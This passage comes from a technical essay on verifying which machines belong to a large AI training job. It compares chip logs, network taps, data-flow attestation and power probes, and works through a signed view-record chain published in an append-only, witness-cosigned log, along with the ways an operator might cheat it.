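The speed limit is also becoming less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication. The taxonomy cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the openly trained Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters. The taxonomy rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits in the surrounding network equipment as near-term.

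### Joining the logs of individual chips

Shavit's snapshots could also help a verifier reconstruct a job's membership afterwards. The verifier would compare the piece of a model in each snapshot with the intermediate copies in the transcripts. A match would identify the job and the approximate step. Chips whose snapshots matched the same job at about the same time were probably members together.

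This could work even for machines that have since failed. In one version of the scheme, each chip signs its hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt. Server C's entries would then survive C's failure. The trusted server could also record when each entry arrived, so the chips would not need reliable clocks.

The logs are sparse, however. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that trained for a single day would have only a 9.5% chance of appearing in them. To place most chips in each nine-minute view, every chip would need a snapshot about every nine minutes, or 1,600 times as often. The whole job might have to wait each time a chip paused to take one.

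Logs can expose an undeclared job on a known chip, but not a chip that is missing from the directory. A chip with no log entries could have been idle, broken or exempt. Shavit expects to exempt some chips because firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for training runs of 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The least mature part of the proposal is the test of whether a transcript is genuine. Researchers have only partial methods for this, and some have already faked transcripts successfully.

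### Watching the network between machines

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose that auditors install taps on the connections between servers. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the operator publishes hashes that commit it to its data, starting model and architecture.
2. During training, the taps hash the traffic between servers, and the GPUs hash some of their intermediate results.
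3. The auditor picks a step. The operator has to prove that the committed procedure produced the hashed traffic and results.

The proof is zero-knowledge, so the auditor learns that the claim is true without seeing the model or data.

Taps help check departures because they can stay on a machine after it leaves a job. If server C joined an undeclared job with other servers, the tap on C would record its traffic with them, whereas it would record no traffic if C was switched off. An undeclared server that exchanged gradients with A would produce traffic inconsistent with the declared job.

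The taps can't capture data moving between GPUs inside a server, so a secret job small enough for one server could go undetected. Auditors would also have to make sure that the operator had not laid extra cables that bypass the taps.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of this comes from making the GPUs' arithmetic exactly repeatable. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs.

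A cluster of 12,500 servers would need at least as many taps. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would receive roughly 100 gigabytes of traffic between servers every second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. The taps would therefore have to process the data immediately or keep only a sample. They would also need unencrypted traffic or a copy of the key, which makes them hard to use with encrypted clusters.

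A cheaper version replaces the auditor's own taps with network cards that have attested firmware, but the verifier then has to trust the cards. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated that a working proof of concept was about three years away. Their design covers only the initial training of models that use all their parameters for every token, and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres.

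### Following the data instead of the machines

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that attests each operation on the data in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model on their own data and a central organisation combines the updates. Each time protected software processes some data, the hardware signs a record containing hashes of the input, the code and the output. One operation's output is the next one's input, so the records form a graph from the original data to the finished model. An auditor can check the whole graph.

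In a training cluster, this would define membership by contribution. An undeclared server could not add a gradient unnoticed, because the gradient would have no signed record of its origin. A server that left would stop appearing in the graph. The graph may be all a verifier needs to find out what went into one model. However, if server C left to train a different model, the first model's graph would not show that work.

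The prototype reduced training throughput by less than 12%. It runs on existing AMD processors and is slightly less secure than the full design, which needs small changes to the hardware. The number of records could be a problem in a large cluster. With 20-second steps and Meta's 12 replicas, one record per replica per step would produce about 52,000 records a day, and one per GPU per step would produce about 425 million.

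*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model. The system does not attest the accelerators. Instead, it divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps, and the company commits to hashes of the data at the edges of each block. The customer later chooses blocks at random, and a protected processor repeats their calculations.

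This check needs no membership list because the result should be the same, apart from small rounding errors, whichever machines did the work. But a job that ran partly on smuggled chips would also pass.

### Reading the supply current

A verifier can also measure how much electricity a chip draws. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector learned to recognize the permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model), without seeing any examples of training. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds.

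Probing could be a good way to check machines that have left a job. If C is supposed to be idle while it waits for repair, a probe could reveal that it is training. However, the verifier can only probe servers it has found.

The weak point is the verifier's recording of permitted work, which is made on the operator's machine. Kimpson added 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 periods that set the alarm threshold. In one test, the detector then missed all the training that ran alongside inference. The detector still recognised ordinary training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no obvious sign of the problem.

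If the test workloads that Amazon runs on machines removed for repair resemble training, adding those workloads to the permitted work might accidentally prevent the detector from recognizing training.

The probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but if the same rate held across 100,000 GPUs, they would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Kimpson also used a small model on a single GPU, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work in a cluster, or whether a recording from server C would be valid for the server that replaces it.

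### The case for certifying views anyway

Supporters of certified views can accept all these methods and argue that they work better with a view chain. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a view chain would be the operator's declaration of membership, and each of the alternatives could use it:

| Method | What a view record would add |
|---|---|
| Larger pool | Which machines were training and which were spare |
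| Logs on each chip | Which chips should have entries for a given period |
| Network taps | Which machines' gradients to include when repeating a step |
| Data-flow records | Whether a machine stopped contributing because it left |
| Supply current | Whether to compare a machine with training, idling or repair |

In their tap proposal, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues require the operator to reproduce a step exactly. A sum of gradients depends on which machines contributed and, because of rounding, on the order of addition. In the earlier torchft example, replica C was absent from step 100 to step 139, so if the auditor picked step 120, the operator would have to repeat it with only A, B and D. A signed view record would stop the operator from choosing whichever membership list made the proof work.

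View records also take little work to produce and can save work elsewhere. A cluster might need 160 a day, compared with 12,500 taps or 100,000 current probes. When one of Meta's 12 replicas was offline, a verifier could concentrate on readings from that replica's 8,192 GPUs instead of all 98,000.

Critics can reply that the operator may leave a server out of the views, and that only taps, sensors or inspections would find it. With a tap on every server, a verifier could work out the membership from the traffic and ignore the operator's list.

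The best answer to this is that, without a declaration, an operator could wait to see what the taps had found and then invent an innocent explanation. Shavit makes a similar point about transcripts, which the operator has to commit to before knowing how the verifier will test them. A signed record that C left at step 100 because of a hardware fault would likewise commit the operator before it knew which machines the verifier would check.

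## One view change worked through, from failure to outside check

No published standard defines a signed record of which machines belong to a training job. *Cascadia* (2026) describes one of the closer existing systems, which runs finished AI models across many machines. Each machine keeps a signed log of its requests and of any changes in admission to the group, and each entry contains a hash of the previous one. An ordinary software key identifies each machine, so the log contains no evidence about hardware. The example in this section adds that evidence, though other designs could serve the same purpose.

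### Ten minutes in a job with 98,304 GPUs

The job has 16 replicas of 6,144 GPUs each, running on 12,288 eight-GPU servers in total. It recovers from failures the same way Meta's system does. Server C belongs to replica 7, and server E is a standby.

1. At 12:20, C fails during step 9,001. The other replicas wait for replica 7's gradients until a timeout expires, which Salpekar and colleagues set at 60 seconds, the length of three normal steps.
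2. At 12:23, the other 15 replicas start step 9,001 again without replica 7.
3. At 12:30, they finish step 9,021. Replica 7 has rebooted with E in C's place and rejoins for step 9,022. It sends a gradient of zero for that step and trains on data from step 9,023.

This failure causes two view changes. View 211 has all 16 replicas and ends with step 9,000. View 212 has 15 replicas and lasts 21 steps. View 213 has 16 replicas again, with E instead of C.

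### The departure record and the return record

| Field | Record 212: departure | Record 213: return |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Job J, attempt 1 | Job J, attempt 1 |
| View number | 212 | 213 |
| Previous record | Hash of record 211 | Hash of record 212 |
| Last step of the old view | 9,000 | 9,021 |
| First step of the new view | 9,001 | 9,022 |
| Members | 92,160 GPUs, with their Merkle root | 98,304 GPUs, with their Merkle root |
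| Out | Replica 7, offline; C's eight GPUs, failed (memory error) | None |
| In | None | Replica 7, with E's eight GPUs in C's place |
| First step with data from the arrivals | None | 9,023 |
| Evidence | Hash of the diagnostic data and of statements from the remaining servers | Hash of new evidence from replica 7's 768 servers |
| Software | Hash of the approved measurements | The same hash |
| Signature | The coordinator's | The coordinator's |

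Each record closes one view and opens the next, because nobody knows a view's last step until the view has ended.

The recorded reason for a departure may be only a first guess, so record 212 may need a later correction. In Meta's job with about 32,000 GPUs, GPU memory faults were the most common cause of interruptions, accounting for 155 out of 678. Another 37 interruptions came from corrupted numbers, which Salpekar and colleagues traced to seven servers. Some of those investigations took several days.

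The software field has to cover several layers. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an NVIDIA GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurements of components such as firmware and configuration, but the report does not cover the training code. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to include it, in which the processor's and GPU's keys sign a record of the software present at the start and a session key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. The software field could then commit to the expected values for the firmware, the virtual machine and the training code.

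### Storage and short proofs

In the membership list, each GPU appears as a 32-byte fingerprint of its permanent device key. The attestation key would be a poor choice because it changes with the firmware. The full list takes up

98,304 × 32 bytes = 3.1 megabytes

At 160 views a day, a new list for every view would take about 500 megabytes a day, or 184 gigabytes a year. A data centre could easily store that, but each list would repeat nearly all of the previous one. Records 212 and 213 together name only 16 GPUs, which takes 512 bytes. Even if each record took 1 kilobyte with its hashes and signature, a day's records would take 160 kilobytes.

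The Merkle root lets the operator prove that one GPU is a member without sending the list. Each replica has its own tree, and the 16 replica roots form a small tree at the top. A proof that one of E's GPUs is in replica 7 needs at most 13 hashes, since 6,144 is less than 2^13. Four more connect replica 7 to the top, for a total of at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. When replica 7 goes offline, the coordinator puts a fixed "empty" value in its place and leaves the other 15 trees alone.

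A verifier can also confirm that nothing else changed between views 211 and 213. Suppose E's GPUs take over C's eight neighbouring places in the list. The operator supplies 14 hashes that summarise the rest of the job. Combining them with C's eight fingerprints should give the root of view 211, and combining the same 14 hashes with E's fingerprints should give the root of view 213. If both match, the verifier knows that the two views differ only in those eight places, without needing the other 98,296 fingerprints.

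### What each signature proves

If the coordinator signs as an ordinary program, its signature proves that whoever holds its key issued the record and cannot later deny it. The operator holds the key, so the signature is no evidence that the record is accurate.

A coordinator inside attested hardware can prove more, because the verifier knows what software produced the record. That software could be written to sign only one version of record 212. *Pearl* (2026), which describes a way to order blockchain transactions using protected hardware, explains the limits of such a signature. The protected program receives only what its host forwards, and the host can withhold a signed result. The host also chooses the timestamps, and the program checks only that each is later than the last. An operator could therefore send the coordinator a false report that C had failed.

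*Pearl*'s protected program also keeps a list of what it has signed, because a host that could delete an entry could get the same transaction signed twice. A training coordinator would need to keep its last view number in the same way. The operator might instead start a second copy of the coordinator, which would sign its own record 212. The verifier should therefore accept only records signed with the coordinator key named in an earlier record.

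Signatures from the members add evidence from inside the job. In Meta's system, GPUs with the same rank exchange gradients in a ring, so each has only two partners, both in other replicas. The server's processor makes and breaks these connections, and attested software there could sign a list of each GPU's partners. If the ring follows the replicas' numbers, GPUs in replica 6 would list partners in replicas 5 and 7 during view 211, and in replicas 5 and 8 during view 212. All 6,144 rings should then close without replica 7. An extra replica could not join the rings unless its neighbours listed it or the operator had broken their attested software.

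These statements do not cover traffic inside a replica. Their 12,288 signatures, at 64 bytes each, take up about 0.8 megabytes, so the record contains only a hash of the statements, and the verifier can ask for a sample.

An outside witness can sign a record without knowing anything about the machines. The signature proves that the record existed by a certain time and extends the history the witness saw before, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

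The example uses all of these except the ordinary coordinator. An attested coordinator signs each record, the evidence field commits to the members' statements, and outside witnesses sign the log where the operator publishes the records.

### Checking the standby before the failure

The verifier can do most of its work on E while E is in the standby pool. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a program attests each machine during start-up, before the operating system has fully loaded. A similar program could attest E. The verifier would check E's certificates, compare its measurements with the reference values and add its eight GPUs to a list of approved standbys. An inspector could also visit the machine.

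When E joins the job, its hardware signs a short statement that identifies the job, the view number and E's place in replica 7, and includes a recent value that nobody could have predicted. The verifier can check this statement very quickly. A GPU whose firmware had changed since the first check would sign with a different key, and the verifier would detect the difference.

Replica 7's other 767 servers have rebooted, so they need fresh evidence too. At the speed measured in the *EnclaveX* tests, running ten checks at a time would cover all 768 servers in about 90 seconds, while the replica is still offline.

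During the recovery, the coordinator admits replica 7 at 12:30 and publishes record 213 without needing the outside verifier's approval. The verifier checks the record afterwards and, if it finds a problem, can dispute every step from 9,022 onwards. The parties have to accept this delay in advance, because by the time the verifier finds a problem, the model may include gradients from a server that failed the check.

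### Publishing the records in an append-only log

Certificate Transparency is a working model for publishing the records. Web browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm which key belongs to which site, and a careless or dishonest authority could issue a certificate to an impostor. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public logs that allow only additions, where a site's owner can look for certificates it never requested. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a similar log for AI agents, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on linking time-stamped documents by hashes.

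In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a more general version, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, take their examples from software but note that the format also suits statements about hardware. A view record could go through it as follows:

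1. The coordinator signs record 212, with job J as its subject.
2. The log service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which could reject any record whose view number does not follow the last one.
3. The service adds the record to the log and returns a receipt.
4. Anyone with access to the log can retrieve all the records for job J.

The service must also register the policy in the log, much as CCF does with its list of approved code. The rule about view numbers is needed because a SCITT log may otherwise list entries in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them. Birkholz and colleagues also warn that issuers can register false statements or hold some back. The IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which defines the web interface for submitting statements, was still a draft in May 2026.

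A log's operator could show different versions of the log to different people. According to *NovaFabric*, the Certificate Transparency standard described this danger and called on users to compare what they had seen, but left the method to future work. Newer logs use outside witnesses instead. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, a short summary of the log's whole contents. A witness checks that the checkpoint extends the last one it saw, then adds its own signature, which the specification *tlog cosignature* calls a cosignature.

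Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only the latest checkpoint from each log. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda used fewer than 500 lines of code to add such a log to a directory of encryption keys. Collecting signatures from two out of three witnesses delayed each checkpoint by less than a second.

If the training log issued a checkpoint every minute, witnesses would sign 1,440 a day. E's statement could use the latest signed checkpoint as its unpredictable value, because the operator cannot produce the witnesses' signatures in advance. E must then have signed the statement after that checkpoint and before the first one that includes the statement's hash. This dates the statement to within a few minutes without relying on a clock in the cluster.

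### The verifier's checks in order

Suppose the verifier last read the log at noon and accepted view 211. At 12:35 it reads the log again and makes these checks:

1. Enough witnesses have signed the latest checkpoint, and their timestamps are recent. Otherwise the operator could hide new records by supplying an old checkpoint.
2. The new checkpoint extends the one from noon, with no earlier entry changed or removed.
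3. Records 212 and 213 are in the log.
4. The coordinator named in the earlier records signed both, and its own attestation is still valid.
5. The view numbers, hashes and steps follow on from each other. View 211 ends at step 9,000 and view 212 starts at 9,001, for example.
6. The Merkle roots changed only as the records describe.
7. E was an approved standby, its statement contains a recent checkpoint, and the evidence from replica 7 matches the software field. The remaining servers' statements about their partners agree with each other.
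8. Neither C nor E appears in the current view of another job.

The second and third checks use proofs in a standard format. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) specifies the order of the calculations. To confirm that a record is in the log, the verifier works through the proof and then checks the signature, as with a CCF receipt. To confirm that a log has only grown, it checks the signature first. Steele and colleagues recommend that software return a single pass or fail for the two together, so that nobody accepts a valid signature attached to an invalid proof.

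The consequences of a failed check depend on which check failed. If the coordinator has signed two different versions of record 212, the signatures prove it to anyone. If one of the 768 servers has old firmware, the operator may have made an ordinary mistake. If some of the evidence is missing, the verifier should answer "unknown" for the steps that depend on it.

A verifier that has not checked the chain for weeks could skip ahead, as a blockchain light client does, but it would then miss the individual departures.

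### An invented departure

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part, because a cheating operator will choose the violation that is hardest to detect. For a view chain, that violation is probably a faked failure. The operator shuts down a healthy server C, reports a memory error and moves C to a hidden job. The two records are accurate except for the reason, so all eight checks could succeed.

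If the operator reported 8 false departures a day among 80 real failures, it would free 64 GPUs a day. After two months the hidden job would have 3,840 GPUs, about as many as the secret training run in the earlier inspection example. The operator would also need 3,840 replacement GPUs for the declared job.

The best defence is to make the operator account for C after it leaves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests three measures for chips with built-in guarantee processors:

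- Chips log when they are on or off, and their owner explains the off periods to inspectors.
- Owners dispose of failed chips in a way that others can verify.
- Chips confirm their approximate location, which would reveal a secret move to another site.

A view chain could add a follow-up record for each departed machine, listing it as repaired, still under repair or destroyed. If 80 servers failed each day and repairs took a day on average, about 80 servers would be under repair at any time. Inspectors could visit a random sample of them, and a steady rise in the number under repair would be a warning sign.

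The operator could still use machines for hidden work during the repair period. Eighty servers have 640 GPUs, or 0.65% of the cluster. The verifier would still need a power meter, a network tap or an inspector to find out what those GPUs were doing.

### Four other ways to cheat

An operator could list the same GPUs in two jobs while unapproved chips did some of the work. A verifier with both membership lists can find any GPU fingerprint listed in both jobs at the same time. The verifier has to compare times because a GPU may legitimately leave one job at 12:10 and join another at 12:30.

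This comparison would miss an undeclared second job, because that job has no list to compare. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips with guarantee processors log what data they send and which other chips they send it to. Those logs could expose a hidden job, but today's GPUs do not have these processors.

An operator might also list machines that do nothing for the declared job, so that their time seems accounted for. It is normal for replica 7 to send a zero gradient at step 9,022, but not to keep sending zeros for the next hundred steps. The record shows when each new machine should start to contribute, but the operator supplies that information. A verifier can test it by comparing the declared computation with the cluster's capacity, as Baker and colleagues suggest.

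That comparison can leave a large gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a declared run of 10^25 operations might really take 1.5 × 10^25. An operator who falsely claimed to repeat calculations could hide a third of the cluster's work, equivalent to 32,768 GPUs in this job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a stricter method that hashes all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The verifier picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching inputs and outputs so that a separate facility can reproduce the traffic. After enough successful checks, the verifier can be fairly confident that the cluster had no time left for hidden work. The paper only sketches how this facility would operate.

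If an inspector found C in a hidden job, the operator could also try to add a backdated record showing that C had left the declared job the day before. The log prevents this because witnesses have already signed a day's checkpoints without that record. Since the operator can choose the time written in the record, the verifier should rely on the witnesses' timestamps or its own clock. Kekatos and colleagues also put the clock that detects silent machines on the verifier's side, because an attacker who silences a machine also silences its time signal.

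The rules also need a deadline for publishing a record. In the example, detecting the failure and forming the new view takes three minutes, so the deadline has to be longer. But with a five-minute deadline, an operator caught at 12:20 would have until 12:25 to publish a false explanation.

Witnesses also make a split history harder to create. If each checkpoint needs signatures from two of three witnesses, at least one witness must sign both of any two conflicting checkpoints, so a single dishonest witness would be enough to split the history. If each checkpoint needs five signatures out of seven, the attack would take three dishonest witnesses.

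A low threshold can fail even if every witness is honest. If the threshold is three signatures out of ten, the log could show one history to three witnesses and a different one to three others. Valsorda warns that anyone monitoring such a log would need signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any eight must include at least one of the three that another user relied on.

An operator could also register a second chain for the same job in another log, so an agreement should specify one log and one set of witnesses. SCITT allows a log service whose signing key has leaked to return to an earlier point and issue new receipts. An operator who controlled the service could fake a leak, much like a false recovery in CCF, so the verifier should again keep its old receipts.

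### Commercial secrets

An AI company could object that these records expose too much. They show how large the cluster is, how fast training is going, how often the hardware fails and when the software changes. Information about firmware could also help attackers choose targets. Baker and colleagues treat this as a serious constraint, because leaks during verification could create security risks as well as reveal trade secrets.

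The operator can keep the records out of the public log because SCITT allows an issuer to register a hash in place of a sensitive document. The operator would publish the hash of record 212 and give the full record only to the verifier.

Hashing each field separately would let the operator disclose one field at a time, but a plain hash does not protect a short field. If there are six possible reasons for a departure, anyone can hash all six and see which one matches. Adding a different random number to each field before hashing it prevents this.

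A Merkle tree over these hashes then allows selective disclosure. Apart from the signature, the example record has 11 fields, so four hashes are enough to prove what one of them contains. An export-control agency could ask for proof that a particular GPU is in the job and learn nothing about the software or the reasons for failures. The length of the membership proof would still reveal the cluster's approximate size, unless the operator padded the list with empty entries.

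Even hashed entries would reveal when the membership changed. The operator could hide the timing by adding exactly one entry per minute, which would either commit to any new records or confirm that the view had not changed. Outsiders would see 1,440 similar entries a day and could not count the failures. After a year, the log would have about 526,000 entries, and proving that the log contained a particular entry would take at most 20 hashes.

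The operator would have to store the original records and evidence carefully. Valsorda's directory saves each encryption key before adding its hash to the log, because losing the key would look the same as refusing to reveal it. Similarly, if the operator lost E's evidence, a verifier could not tell whether the operator had lost it by accident or was withholding it.

The verifier would still see the full records, which might be unacceptable if it worked for a rival government. Some checks may not need the full records. Valsorda hides users' email addresses with a verifiable random function, a type of hash that only the holder of a secret key can compute but that others can check. An operator could apply the same function, with one key, to all its GPUs' fingerprints. A GPU in two jobs would then produce the same value in both lists, so the verifier could spot the duplicate without knowing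 which GPU it was.

To check that the operator calculated the values correctly, the verifier could ask for the fingerprints behind a random sample. If 1,000 of the 98,304 values were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The operator would have to identify only those 300 GPUs instead of the whole cluster.
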